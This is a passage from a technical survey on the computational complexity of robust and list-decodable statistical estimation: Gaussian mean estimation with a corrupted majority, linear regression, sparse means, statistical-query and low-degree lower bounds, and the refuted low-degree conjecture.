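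The 2017 algorithm runs in time (n/α)^(O(log(1/α))), which includes the extra factor (1/α)^(O(log(1/α))). This factor is quasi-polynomial in 1/α even in low dimension, and the hidden-direction bounds do not show that it is necessary. It makes little difference when n is at least a fixed power of 1/α, because it is then at most n^(O(log(1/α))).

The usual shorthand, "quasi-polynomial in 1/α", does not make the dependence on the dimension explicit. Diakonikolas and colleagues used the same wording in 2016 for the case when only a minority of the data are corrupted, and their exponent there was a smaller power of the logarithm.

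### The errors at realistic clean shares

The table compares the scale of the optimal error with α^(−1/k), omitting constants. The last two columns give the distance μ that the 2017 polynomial construction allows for two and four matched moments when its height is computed exactly.

| Clean share α | √ln(1/α) | α^(−1/2) | α^(−1/4) | α^(−1/6) | Actual μ, k = 2 | Actual μ, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
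| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 | 32 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 |

The values in the last two columns are far smaller than the powers of 1/α in the middle columns, which suggest a steady trade-off between error and computing time. With four matched moments and one clean point in a thousand, the clean mean is 1.2 standard deviations from the origin, which is less than √ln(1/α). A lower bound based on this instance applies to errors below the optimal scale and does not explain why an algorithm would struggle to reach that scale. The four-moment construction reaches a distance of √ln(1/α) only when the clean share falls to about 1 in 13,000.

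The quasi-polynomial complexity therefore describes how the problem scales as α becomes very small. When a tenth or a hundredth of the data are clean, the known theorems barely constrain the added complexity of moving from one column to the next. Better constructions could improve the constants.

### An adversary that can only hide data

Some of the difficulty might come from the adversary's freedom to invent data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, study an adversary that can only remove data. Every data point starts out clean. The adversary chooses a function r(x) between 0 and ε, and a point at x goes missing with probability r(x). For example, people with depression are more likely to leave questionnaires incomplete.

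The results cover every ε between 0 and 1, so the adversary may hide more than half of the data. Each point stays visible with probability at least α = 1 − ε. The visible data therefore have a density at least α times that of the clean Gaussian, so they form a list-decoding instance with a clean share of at least α. But the learner does not need a list here, because hiding points cannot create a second cluster that looks exactly like the first. With enough data, a single estimate can come within any distance δ of the true mean.

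Even if every point must survive with probability at least 0.1, the adversary can make clean points from N(0.5, 1) in one dimension look like N(0, 1) except in the tails. It lets a point at x survive with probability 0.316·e^(−x/2 + 1/8), which lies between 0.1 and 1 for x between about −2.05 and 2.55. Within this interval, which contains 97% of a standard Gaussian, the visible points have exactly the shape of N(0, 1).

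For a general δ, the disguise works out to a distance of order Λ/δ. A learner has to wait for points beyond that distance, which is why even unlimited computing time does not help below about

n/(αδ²) + exp(Θ((Λ/δ)²))

data points. The dimension appears only in the first term, and only to the first power.

The efficient algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs far more data in high dimension. With k = (Λ/δ)², it uses (kn)^O(k)/ε² data points. It begins with a list-decoder, since no other efficient method is known to give even a rough estimate when most of the data may be missing. It then runs a tournament to select a candidate from the list that is nearly as good as the best. Around this candidate, it computes moments up to order k, finds the few directions in which they are large, and searches exhaustively within those directions to complete the estimate. The number of directions does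 not depend on n, but the search adds a factor of exp(e^(Õ(k))/ε²) to the running time, where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

For the lower bound, they design an adversary that hides points so that the visible ones match m moments of N(0, 1) along a secret direction. An SQ algorithm then needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of n^(−m/16), where

m ≈ γ²/log γ, up to a constant, and γ = (1/δ)·ln(1/(1 − ε/2)).

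Similar bounds hold for low-degree polynomials and threshold tests.

At high corruption rates, this formula is much weaker than the algorithm's exponent. The logarithm in γ contains ε/2 because the proof uses half of the adversary's budget to disguise the middle of the distribution and keeps the rest for a correction. As ε approaches 1, the logarithm approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas Λ grows without limit. With 99% corruption, the logarithm is 0.68 and Λ is 4.6, so their squares differ by a factor of about 45. The theorem still applies when most of the data are missing, but it does not show that the problem keeps getting harder as the clean share shrinks. This weakness probably comes from the way the proof divides the budget. The adversary in the example above multiplies the density by √α in the middle of the interval, and its disguise extends to about Λ/(2δ).

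### Applying the same disguise to list-decoding

The 2017 construction cancels all of the clean points' moments with a polynomial bounded between −1 and 1. Disguising the middle of the distribution first is more efficient. Combined with the statistical query (SQ) theorems, this removes the log log(1/α) factor from the comparison between the lower bounds and the known algorithms.

Suppose the clean mean μ is at most √Λ. The clean part αN(μ, 1) has at most half the density of N(0, 1) at every x up to

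B = μ/2 + ln(1/(2α))/μ.

Below B, the outliers can be chosen so that the whole data set has exactly the standard Gaussian density. Beyond B, the outliers themselves have the Gaussian density, and the clean points add an excess with total mass at most ½·e^(−B²/2).

A polynomial correction now only has to cancel the first k moments of this small excess. If the correction is spread from −√k to √k, the same Legendre argument shows that its height is at most about (2B/√k)^k·e^(−B²/2). The Gaussian density on that interval is at least about 0.4·e^(−k/2). For k = B²/10, the bound on the height is about e^(−0.32B²) and the density is of order e^(−0.05B²), so the correction is smaller than the density once B is large. The outlier density also stays below twice the Gaussian density.

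The outliers can therefore match a number of moments of order (Λ/μ)². At μ = √Λ this is of order Λ, and inserting the resulting distribution into the SQ theorems gives a cost of

n^(Ω(log(1/α))).

This matches the best algorithm up to the constant in the exponent. Without the disguise, the wider correction still gives order Λ moments when μ is any fixed multiple of √Λ. The bound therefore still applies to algorithms whose error is a large constant times √Λ, but with a smaller constant in the exponent.

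### Longer lists

An error of smaller order than √log(1/α) requires a list of superpolynomial length, and Chen and colleagues determine how long it has to be. They prove that a list of

exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

candidates is enough to come within any distance ε of the true mean, where ε now stands for the error. The length does not depend on the dimension, and no list can be much shorter, since they also prove a lower bound of exp(Ω(log²(1/α)/ε²)). At ε = √log(1/α), both expressions are powers of 1/α, in line with the older results.

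Their efficient algorithm takes time

n^(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)) + exp(exp(Õ(log²(1/α)/ε²))).

The algorithm first runs the 2022 list-decoder to get within O(√Λ) of the mean. Around each candidate, it removes outliers until the averages of high-degree Hermite polynomials are small enough, then finds a subspace that nearly contains the true mean. The dimension of this subspace depends only on α and ε. The algorithm then tries a fine grid of centres in the subspace, using a convex program to check whether some weighted set of αN points has nearly Gaussian moments around each centre. The doubly exponential term comes from this search.

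When α and ε are fixed, the running time is polynomial in n, but the exponents are enormous. Chen and colleagues use α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01 as an example of small constants. For these values, log²(1/α)/ε² is about 19,000, and their analysis uses moments of order 100 times that. If the error ε is 1 instead, log²(1/α)/ε² is about 2.

Such a list is useful when a learner can use a few trusted points to choose among the candidates. About log²(1/α)/ε⁴ trusted points are enough for this, whereas averaging trusted points without the list takes about n/ε². The list therefore reduces the number of trusted points needed only when the dimension n exceeds roughly log²(1/α)/ε², which is tens of thousands in the example.

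The main results of Chen and colleagues include a lower bound on the length of the list but none on the computing time. The disguise construction gives a lower bound on computing time for SQ algorithms. When the clean mean is at a distance proportional to ε, the outliers match on the order of Λ²/ε² moments, so the computing time is n^(Ω(log²(1/α)/ε²)) unless the list is exponentially long in n. Allowing the longer list therefore makes small errors possible, but achieving them still takes a lot of computation. Within the SQ model, the dimension-dependent part of the algorithm's computing time cannot be improved by much. The doubly exponential part may well be avoidable.

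The table lists the SQ lower bounds and the known algorithms, which match up to constants in the exponent. It omits factors that depend only on α and the target error.

| Target error | Moments needed | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| α^(−γ), for a fixed γ > 0 | 1/γ | n^Θ(1/γ) |
| log^b(1/α), for a fixed b > 1/2 | log(1/α)/log log(1/α) | n^Θ(log(1/α)/log log(1/α)) |
| √log(1/α) | log(1/α) | n^Θ(log(1/α)) |
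| A constant ε, with a longer list | log²(1/α)/ε² | n^Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²) |

Accepting an error of log(1/α) instead of √log(1/α) reduces the exponent in the running time by only a factor of log log(1/α). For the running time to be polynomial in both n and 1/α, a learner must accept an error that is a power of 1/α.

### Clean data with only bounded moments

This close agreement depends on the clean data being Gaussian or similarly well behaved. If we know only that the clean distribution has bounded q-th moments in every direction, the optimal error is of order α^(−1/q), but for a long time the best polynomial-time guarantee was α^(−1/2), which uses only the variance.

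The obstacle is again verifying moment bounds for arbitrary points, for which sum-of-squares algorithms need an efficiently checkable proof. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm*, give proofs that overstate the bound by a factor of at most n^(1/4 − 1/(2q)). The resulting list-decoder has error

n^(1/4 − 1/(2q))·α^(−2/q).

For q = 4, the new guarantee is n^(1/8)·α^(−1/2), which is no improvement on the old guarantee of α^(−1/2). For q = 8, it is n^(3/16)·α^(−1/4), which is smaller than the old one when α is below n^(−3/4). For example, in 10,000 dimensions with one clean point in 10,000, the q = 8 guarantee is about 56 and the old one is 100, while the optimal scale is about 3.

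The hidden-direction bounds do not explain this gap, since for q = 8 they do not rule out an algorithm that reaches α^(−1/8) using a fixed power of n. The evidence of hardness instead concerns the verification step. A fast enough algorithm that approximates the largest q-th moment within a constant factor would refute the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to find small, poorly connected groups of vertices in a network. This evidence does not apply to a list-decoder that avoids the verification step.

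### When the majority consists of other clusters

In many data sets, the points outside a given cluster belong to other clusters. With m equally large Gaussian clusters, α is 1/m, and a list-decoder returns a candidate near every centre. Assigning each point to its nearest candidate then recovers the clusters if they are far enough apart. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this method in 2017 to learn clusters whose centres are about log^(3/2) m apart, in time polynomial in n and m^(log m). Regev and Vijayaraghavan had shown that year that, with unlimited time, a separation of order √log m is necessary and sufficient for learning from polynomially many points.

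When all clusters have variance 1 in every direction, the dimension is no longer raised to a growing power. The data then vary most in the directions that separate the centres, so the algorithm can project the data onto the m − 1 directions of largest variance before computing higher moments.

An adversary would not allow this shortcut. In the earlier example with one clean point in ten at distance 2, the outliers needed a variance of about 0.51 along the secret direction to keep the total variance at 1. If they had variance 1, like an ordinary cluster, the total would be 1.44, which would reveal the direction. More generally, a mixture of Gaussians with variance 1 has extra variance along any direction in which the centres differ, so it cannot match even the first two moments of N(0, 1). The hard instance is therefore not a mixture of this type.

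In 2022 Liu and Li removed the remaining quasi-polynomial factor with an algorithm that clusters Gaussians with identity covariance in polynomial time at nearly the optimal separation. This result removes the sign of a barrier that Charikar and colleagues saw in such clusters, but the lower bounds for list-decoding still hold because they use outliers that are not clusters of this kind.

The barrier applies again when the clusters may be thinner in some directions than in others. This can happen when all clusters share an unknown covariance with variance at most 1 in every direction. The centres can then spread out along a hidden direction while the clusters become narrow enough along it to keep the total variance at 1, as in the parallel pancakes of the original hidden-direction bounds. Diakonikolas, Kane, Pittas and Zarifis proved in 2023 that the SQ complexity of learning such mixtures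 is at least n^(Ω(1/γ)) when the centres are m^γ apart, which matches the known algorithms up to the constant in the exponent.

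## Lower bounds for regression, sparse means and a corrupted minority

In several problems, including Gaussian mean estimation, outliers can hide the clean data by matching moments along a secret direction. How hard the problem is for an efficient algorithm depends on how many moments the outliers can match. For linear regression with a corrupted majority, that number grows as a power of 1/α, rather than logarithmically as in mean estimation. When only a minority of the points are corrupted, the number is so small that polynomial-time algorithms come close to the best possible error.

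### Linear regression with a corrupted majority

In linear regression, each data point consists of n measurements x and a label y. A fraction α of the points are clean and the rest are arbitrary. For clean points, x follows N(0, I) and y = β·x + η, where β is an unknown vector and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The learner has to return a short list of vectors, at least one of which is close to β.

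Diakonikolas, Kane, Pensia, Pittas and Stewart studied this problem in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*. With unlimited computing time, O(n/α³) pairs and O(1/α) candidates are enough for an error of order (σ/α)·√log(1/α). No list of polynomial length can improve on this by more than a factor of order log(1/α). The scale σ/α arises because two candidates can fit some of the same pairs. If β and β′ are γ apart, a clean pair for β also fits β′ when the component of x along β − β′ is at most about σ/γ. This happens with probability about σ/γ, which drops below α once γ exceeds σ/α.

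The known efficient algorithms need far more data. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) and Raghavendra and Yau (2020) gave algorithms based on sum-of-squares. Each needs n^O(1/α⁴) pairs, up to factors that depend only on α, to come within 1/4 of a vector β of length at most 1. This is a modest target, since the zero vector already has error at most 1. For a smaller error η, their exponent grows like 1/(ηα)⁴, and *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) describes a later technique that reduces the exponent to O(log(1/η))/α⁴. The same paper gives an algorithm that recovers β almost exactly when the noise is negligible, but its list is longer, about α^(−poly(1/α)).

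The 2021 lower bound accounts for the power of 1/α in the exponent. It assumes that β has length at most 1, σ is at most α and the dimension is large enough. Under these assumptions, an SQ algorithm that returns a list containing a vector within 1/4 of β must make a query of tolerance at most n^(−Ω(1/√α))/σ, make at least 2^(n^Ω(1)) queries, or return a list of at least 2^(n^Ω(1)) vectors.

The tolerance corresponds to σ²·n^Ω(1/√α) data points. A bound with the same exponent holds for low-degree polynomials. Both bounds vanish as σ approaches zero and the clean pairs approach a hyperplane. According to *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026), low-degree predictions can be wrong in this setting.

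### Hiding the regression vector one label at a time

The adversary treats each value of the label separately, because y behaves differently from the coordinates of x and the outliers therefore cannot make the pairs (x, y) look like a single Gaussian in n + 1 dimensions. Let β = ρv for a unit vector v, with units chosen so that clean labels have variance ρ² + σ² = 1. Among clean pairs with label y, the component of x along v follows N(ρy, σ²), and every perpendicular component is a standard Gaussian. So for each label, the clean points have a hidden-direction distribution, concentrated in a thin slab around ρy along v. The adversary adds outliers with the same label until the mixture matches the moments of N(0, 1) along v.

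The adversary can again match the first two moments. Without noise, clean points with label y lie exactly at y along v. For every clean point at y, the adversary places y² outliers at −1/y. For label 2, a fifth of the points are then at 2 and four fifths at −1/2, so the mean is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and the second moment is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. For label 1/2, four fifths are at 1/2 and a fifth at −2, which gives the same two moments. Since y² averages 1 over the clean labels, half of all the data are clean. Multiplying every position by ρ and adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² restores the noise and leaves both moments unchanged.

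Large labels need more outliers because their clean points are further from the centre. In the published construction, all labels together follow N(0, 1/α), and the clean share among points with label y is

√α · exp(−(1 − α)y²/2).

With α = 1/100, about 10% of the points with label 0 are clean, but only 0.1% of those with label 3. For more than two moments, the proof uses linear-programming duality to show that suitable outliers exist, without giving a formula for them. Outliers that match 2m moments can exist only if the clean share at label y is at most

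1/(h_0(y)² + h_1(y)² + ... + h_m(y)²),

where the h_i are the normalised Hermite polynomials. For m = 1 this is 1/(1 + y²), as in the example. The published proof verifies a slightly stronger condition for m up to a constant times 1/√α, which gives the exponent in the theorem.

A different distribution of labels gives a stronger lower bound. Each h_i(y)² averages 1 over the clean labels, so the data set must contain at least m + 1 points per clean point, and m can be at most 1/α − 1. The adversary can get within a factor of about two of this limit by making the total number of points at each label proportional to the sum of squares above. The rest of the proof then works with m = 1/(2α) − 1, and the lower bound rises to n^Ω(1/α), which is still well below the n^O(1/α⁴) of the known algorithms.

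The table compares the exponents of n, without their constants.

| Clean share α | Mean: ln(1/α) | Regression, published bound: 1/√α | Regression, improved labels: 1/α | Regression, algorithms: 1/α⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 10 | 10^4 |
| 1/100 | 4.6 | 10 | 100 | 10^8 |
| 1/10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 10^4 | 10^16 |

Regression is much harder than mean estimation because the adversary has to hide a different shape. In mean estimation, the clean points are denser than the reference Gaussian beyond a distance of order √log(1/α), and no outliers can cancel that excess. Polynomials of degree about log(1/α) take large values at that distance, so they detect the excess. In regression, the clean points with a given label form a slab with almost no tail. A polynomial of degree m cannot resolve details much narrower than 1/√m, so the outliers only have to leave a gap of about that width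 around the slab. Such a gap contains about 1/√m of a standard Gaussian's mass, which is enough room for the slab until m reaches a power of 1/α.

This difficulty depends on adversarial outliers. If the data consist of r equal-sized groups, each with its own regression vector, a 2020 algorithm by Diakonikolas and Kane learns all r vectors in time quasi-polynomial in r. No SQ algorithm could match this by treating one group as clean and list-decoding with α = 1/r.

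Later work responded to the lower bound by changing the problem. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) assumes that the data arrive in batches, as when each participant in a crowdsourcing project contributes several examples, and that a share α of the batches is clean. The average of y·x over a clean batch estimates β with noise that shrinks as the batch grows, which makes the task more like estimating a mean. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) uses higher moments to reduce the batch size and the error.

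### Sparse means

A mean is s-sparse if at most s of its n coordinates are non-zero. Sparsity greatly reduces the amount of data that a learner with unlimited time needs. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2022) note that O(s·log n)/α³ points are enough for an error of order α^(−1/t) when the clean distribution has bounded t-th moments. The log n factor comes from the search over possible sets of non-zero coordinates.

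Their efficient algorithm needs (t·s·log n)^O(t)/α points and reaches an error of α^(−O(1)/t). It requires the clean data to have light tails and a sum-of-squares proof that their moments are bounded in sparse directions. Gaussian data meet both conditions. The algorithm first replaces the data points with their pairwise differences, which cancels the unknown mean. If the differences have excessive t-th moments in some sparse direction, it randomly discards differences, with a preference for discarding those responsible, and repeats the check. It then links two data points if their difference remains. Starting from a random data point, which is clean with probability α, it trims the point's neighbours to a tightly linked group, averages them and keeps the s largest coordinates. Repeating this from about 1/α random starting points produces the list.

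Sparsity reduces the amount of data needed much more than the running time, which is still polynomial in n^t. For Gaussian data, the algorithm reaches the optimal error with (s·log n)^O(log(1/α)) points, apart from factors that depend only on α.

For the lower bound, the hidden direction v is itself sparse. If two s-sparse directions with equal non-zero entries share only √s coordinates, their inner product is at most 1/√s. The sparsity s therefore replaces the dimension n in the earlier SQ argument. For s up to √n, an SQ algorithm with error below a constant times (tα)^(−1/t) needs either about n^(√s/16) queries or a tolerance of at most

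s^(−(t+1)/4) · exp(O((tα)^(−2/t))),

up to a factor that depends on t. Ignoring the exponential factor, this corresponds to s^((t+1)/2) data points. The low-degree bound is higher, about s^(t+1) points, because it uses directions that share even fewer coordinates. With s = 100, n = 1,000,000 and t = 4, it comes to 10^10 points. The corresponding bound for means that need not be sparse is n^(5/2) = 10^15, and s·ln n is only about 1,400. These figures omit constants and factors of α.

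The same exponential factor weakened the first theorem for ordinary means, and it weakens this bound more because only a power of s offsets it. The 2024 proof that removed the factor for ordinary means lets v range over all directions, so it does not cover the case where v must be sparse. The factor is harmless at the optimal error, where the clean mean is only √log(1/α) from the origin. Using the previous section's disguised outliers with a sparse direction gives a lower bound of s^Ω(log(1/α)), which matches the algorithm apart from the factor of log n and the constant in the exponent.

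### When the corrupted points are a minority

When only a small share ε of the data is corrupted, a single estimate is possible. With unlimited time, O(n/ε²) points are enough for an error of order ε. The error a fast algorithm can achieve depends on whether the adversary can delete clean points as well as add false ones.

The earlier limit on outliers that match two moments still applies when the adversary can only add points. The clean mean can be at most (1 − α)/√α from the origin, which is about ε when α = 1 − ε. An adversary that evades checks of means and variances therefore cannot cause more than the unavoidable error. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gave an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε.

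An adversary that can delete clean points as well as add outliers can do more damage. It removes the rightmost ε share of the clean points, which lie at least about √(2·ln(1/ε)) from the mean, and places its outliers equally far to the left. This moves the mean of the data by order ε·√log(1/ε) but hardly changes the variance. The polynomial-time algorithm of 2016 achieves an error of the same order.

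In their paper on hidden directions, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that SQ algorithms cannot improve on this in polynomial time. They assume that the data come from a distribution within total variation distance ε of N(μ, I), which lets the adversary both remove and add probability. For any c between 0 and 1/2, reaching an error of order ε·log^(1/2−c)(1/ε) requires either 2^(n^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance of

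n^(−Ω(log^(c/2)(1/ε))).

At c = 1/2, the target error is of the optimal order ε, and the complexity is n^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)). The same paper gives an algorithm that achieves this error with complexity n^O(√log(1/ε)), apart from factors that depend on ε. The barrier is again quasi-polynomial, but polynomial-time algorithms lose much less accuracy than they do with a corrupted majority. At ε = 1/1,000, the polynomial-time error is about √ln(1,000) ≈ 2.6 times the optimal error, ignoring constants. With a corrupted majority and α = 1/10,000, using only two moments multiplies the error by about 33.

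Other problems with a corrupted minority have a fixed polynomial gap between the number of points needed with unlimited time and the number needed by efficient algorithms. For sparse means, about s·log n points are enough for constant accuracy given unlimited time, while the known efficient algorithms use about s²·log n. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an SQ algorithm needs s^(2−3c) points or n^Ω(c·s^c) queries to estimate a mean of length 1 within 1/2, even if the adversary only adds an ε = s^(−c/4) share of points. *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022) extends such bounds to low-degree polynomials. For regression with measurements of unknown covariance, *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) shows that SQ algorithms need about n² points to achieve an error of smaller order than √ε. The outliers in that bound match only three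 moments, and the exponent does not grow as the target error shrinks.

### What changes at one half

As ε approaches 1/2, a single answer becomes harder to identify. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, determined the best error for all ε below 1/2. Up to constants, its square is the larger of

n/(N(1 − 2ε)) and ε²·log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

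The first term reflects a loss of usable data, because each corrupted point can cancel out one clean point. With 49% corruption, 100,000 points are about as useful as 2,000 clean ones. The second term grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2, but very slowly. Its square root is about 1.1 at ε = 0.49 and 1.5 at ε = 0.4999.

The quantity δ = 1 − 2ε is twice the distance from ε to one half. In *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024) reach the optimal error √log(1/δ) with n^O(log(1/δ)) points. Any two groups that each contain a 1 − ε share of the data overlap in at least a δ share of it, so if their k-th moments are bounded, their means are within about δ^(−1/k) of each other. Making this distance small requires k to grow like log(1/δ), and the resources needed are similar to those for list-decoding with α replaced by δ.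 Chen and colleagues left open whether polynomial time is enough.

It is enough, because list-decoding is cheap when α is close to 1/2:

1. Run the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues with α = 1/2. The surviving clean points make up at least half of the original sample, so their variance is at most about 2 in every direction. The algorithm returns a bounded number of candidates, one of them within a constant distance of μ.
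2. Compare every two candidates that are more than C·√log(1/δ) apart, for a large constant C. The winner is the one that is nearer to more than half of the data.
3. Return any candidate that loses none of its comparisons.

The candidate near μ wins all its comparisons. Fewer than a δ/4 share of the original clean points lie closer to a distant candidate, and at least a (1 + δ)/2 share remain uncorrupted, so more than half of the data are closer to the good candidate. Any other candidate that loses no comparison must be within C·√log(1/δ) of the good one. The procedure takes time polynomial in n and 1/δ, so the quasi-polynomial running time near one half was due to the method rather than the problem itself.

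When the clean share α falls below one half, the answer therefore changes from a single estimate to a list, but the computation required does not jump. At α = 0.49, a list of bounded length has constant error, and n^O(log(1/α)) is a fixed polynomial. The computation required for an accurate list grows only as α becomes small. The two-moment limit (1 − α)/√α also changes smoothly, from 0.1 at α = 0.9 to 0.7 at α = 0.5 and 9.9 at α = 0.01.

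The table gives the number of data points needed, omitting factors that depend only on α, ε or δ. The lower bounds apply to SQ algorithms that make at most polynomially many queries and return a list of less than exponential length. Unless an entry names another target, the data requirements and lower bounds are for achieving the error in the second column.

| Task | Best error with unlimited computation | Best known efficient cost | Lower bound |
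|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, clean share α | √log(1/α) | n^O(log(1/α)) | n^Ω(log(1/α)) |
| s-sparse mean, clean share α | √log(1/α) | (s·log n)^O(log(1/α)) | s^Ω(log(1/α)) |
| Linear regression, clean share α | σ/α, up to logarithmic factors | n^O(1/α⁴) for error 1/4 | n^Ω(1/√α) as published, n^Ω(1/α) with improved labels, for error 1/4 |
| Mean, small corrupted share ε, adversary adds and deletes | ε | n^O(√log(1/ε)), or polynomial for error ε·√log(1/ε) | n^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)) |
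| Mean, small corrupted share ε, adversary only adds | ε | Polynomial | No superpolynomial bound possible |
| s-sparse mean, small corrupted share ε | ε | s²·log n for constant error | About s² for constant error |
| Mean, corrupted share (1 − δ)/2 with δ small | √log(1/δ) | Polynomial | No superpolynomial bound possible |

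## Whether failure of restricted algorithms is evidence of real hardness

The lower bounds for list-decoding are theorems about particular families of algorithms. Concluding from them that no fast algorithm exists requires two premises. The first is that statistical-query algorithms, low-degree polynomials, threshold tests and sum-of-squares programs all fail on the hard instance, which the theorems prove for certain ranges of degree and sample size. The second is that no efficient algorithm does better on problems of this kind than the best algorithm in these families. This second premise is a generalisation from experience, and researchers have found exceptions.

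Alexander Wein's survey, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, lists dozens of problems on which low-degree polynomials appear to fail in the same regimes as the known polynomial-time algorithms. They include hidden cliques, community detection, Gaussian mixtures and the hidden-direction problem. The two agree because polynomials of degree around log n can imitate spectral methods and several kinds of iterative and local algorithm, and the best known algorithms for these problems tend to be of these types. Efficient list-decoders also fit this pattern because they work by checking the low moments of the data.

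There is less evidence for superpolynomial-time algorithms. Wein knows of no proof that polynomials of degree well above log n succeed where the known superpolynomial-time algorithms do. This matters for list-decoding when the clean share α shrinks as a power of 1/n, because the claim there is that time n^Ω(log n) is unavoidable. The second premise must then hold for quasi-polynomial-time algorithms as well as polynomial-time ones.

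### The low-degree conjecture

In a 2018 PhD thesis, Samuel Hopkins turned the second premise into a precise conjecture. In its simplest form, the data are a network on n vertices, with one bit for each pair of vertices to record whether they are linked. Under the null hypothesis Q, every bit is an independent fair coin flip. Under the alternative P, the network contains some hidden structure. The conjecture has two conditions:

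- Relabelling the vertices does not change the distribution P.
- For some constant c > 0, the low-degree advantage stays bounded as n grows, for polynomials of degree up to (log n)^(1+c).

If both hold, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell Q from a noisy version of P, in which each bit is replaced by a fresh coin flip with fixed probability ε > 0. A more general form covers slower algorithms. If the advantage stays bounded up to degree D, no test running in time n^(D/polylog(n)) succeeds, where polylog(n) is some power of log n.

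The noise is there to rule out algorithms like Gaussian elimination. Suppose a learner receives equations that each give the sum, modulo 2, of three out of n unknown bits, and must decide whether the right-hand sides are random or one hidden assignment satisfies every equation. With n = 10,000, Gaussian elimination needs slightly more than 10,000 equations to do this, whereas low-degree polynomials need about n^(3/2), or a million. But if a small constant share of the equations is wrong, elimination no longer works, and researchers believe that the problem really is hard with fewer than about n^(3/2) equations.

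The symmetry condition is meant to rule out counterexamples built from error-correcting codes. In a suitable code, any small set of positions in a random codeword is distributed like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the codeword from a random string. A decoder can still recognise a slightly damaged codeword, because a random string is usually far from every codeword. Holmgren and Wein pointed out in 2021 that such codes would refute the conjecture if P did not have to be symmetric. Randomly relabelling the positions was supposed to stop the decoder by hiding which is which.

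The hard instance for list-decoding does not formally fall under this conjecture, because its data are a table of real numbers with N rows and n columns, but it informally satisfies the conditions. Under the null hypothesis, all entries are independent standard Gaussians. The symmetry is stronger than the conjecture requires: because the hidden direction is uniformly random, rotating the n-dimensional space does not change the distribution of the data.

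Any list-decoder automatically meets the noise condition. The natural noise for Gaussian data replaces each point x by √(1 − ρ²)·x + ρg, where g is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. This leaves N(0, I) unchanged and turns the clean distribution N(μv, I) into N(√(1 − ρ²)·μv, I). The noisy data are another valid instance with the same clean share and a smaller clean mean, by about 5% for ρ = 0.3. A list-decoder has to succeed on every valid instance, so it has to tolerate this noise.

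### Lattice attacks on discrete distributions

The 2024 SQ theorem also covers discrete distributions A, but Diakonikolas and colleagues point to polynomial-time algorithms for discrete A that need only O(n) data points, however many moments match. The theorem behind the list-decoding lower bound therefore also applies to some easy problems, so any argument for real hardness must rely on something that distinguishes the list-decoding instance from those problems.

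The fast algorithms use lattice-basis reduction, a method for finding small integer solutions to equations with real coefficients. Suppose that v·x is an integer multiple of a known spacing s for every data point x. Any n + 1 points in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can compute coefficients with

c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + ... + c_(n+1)x_(n+1) = 0.

Taking the inner product with v and dividing by s gives

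c_1z_1 + c_2z_2 + ... + c_(n+1)z_(n+1) = 0,

where the z_j are unknown small integers. If the learner knows the coefficients to enough digits, other integer combinations of similar size are very unlikely to come as close to zero. Lattice reduction then finds the z_j, up to a common factor, and solving v·x_j = s·z_j gives v.

For example, when A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, its first three moments match the Gaussian's. Low-degree tests then need about n² points in n dimensions, or 10,000 when n is 100, while lattice reduction needs about 100.

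The lattice-reduction attack relies on near-perfect precision. *A Computational Transition for Detecting Multivariate Shuffled Linear Regression by Low-Degree Polynomials* (Li, 2025) notes that such algorithms appear to fail even when the noise is exponentially small in a power of n. In the list-decoding mixture, the clean points are spread over a full standard deviation along v, so there is no integer relation to find. The outliers are also continuously distributed. In the published construction their density jumps at −1 and 1, where the correction polynomial stops, but the adversary can smooth out the jumps by adding the noise described above. Lattice reduction therefore gives no reason to doubt the barrier for Gaussian list-decoding, but it does show that an SQ bound is not sufficient evidence by itself.

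### Counterexamples built from codes

Hopkins's conjecture stood for about seven years, until August 2025, when Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues refuted its general form in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. Their counterexample satisfies every condition of the conjecture, including noise.

Their example uses list-decoding in its original sense, for error-correcting codes. The hidden structure is a random polynomial over a finite field, whose values determine the links of the network. Any small set of links looks exactly like coin flips, so the advantage is zero up to degree n^(1−O(ε)). By the usual rule of thumb, a test should take nearly exponential time. But a list-decoding algorithm can find all polynomials that agree with the data unusually often, even when most of the values are wrong. For a purely random network, there are typically none. The relabelling hides about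 log n special vertices that the decoder needs. Trying every choice of these vertices takes time n^O(log n), which is slow but far from exponential.

A method with that running time could reduce the amount of data needed for list-decoding of means, but not the running time. The known algorithm takes time n^O(log(1/α)), which is at most n^O(log n) as long as α is at least a fixed power of 1/n.

Buhai and colleagues also describe a version for rectangular tables, in which rows can be exchanged only with rows and columns only with columns. The test runs in polynomial time for these tables. A data set of N points with n coordinates is such a table, so the most natural extension of the conjecture to list-decoding had already been refuted in 2025.

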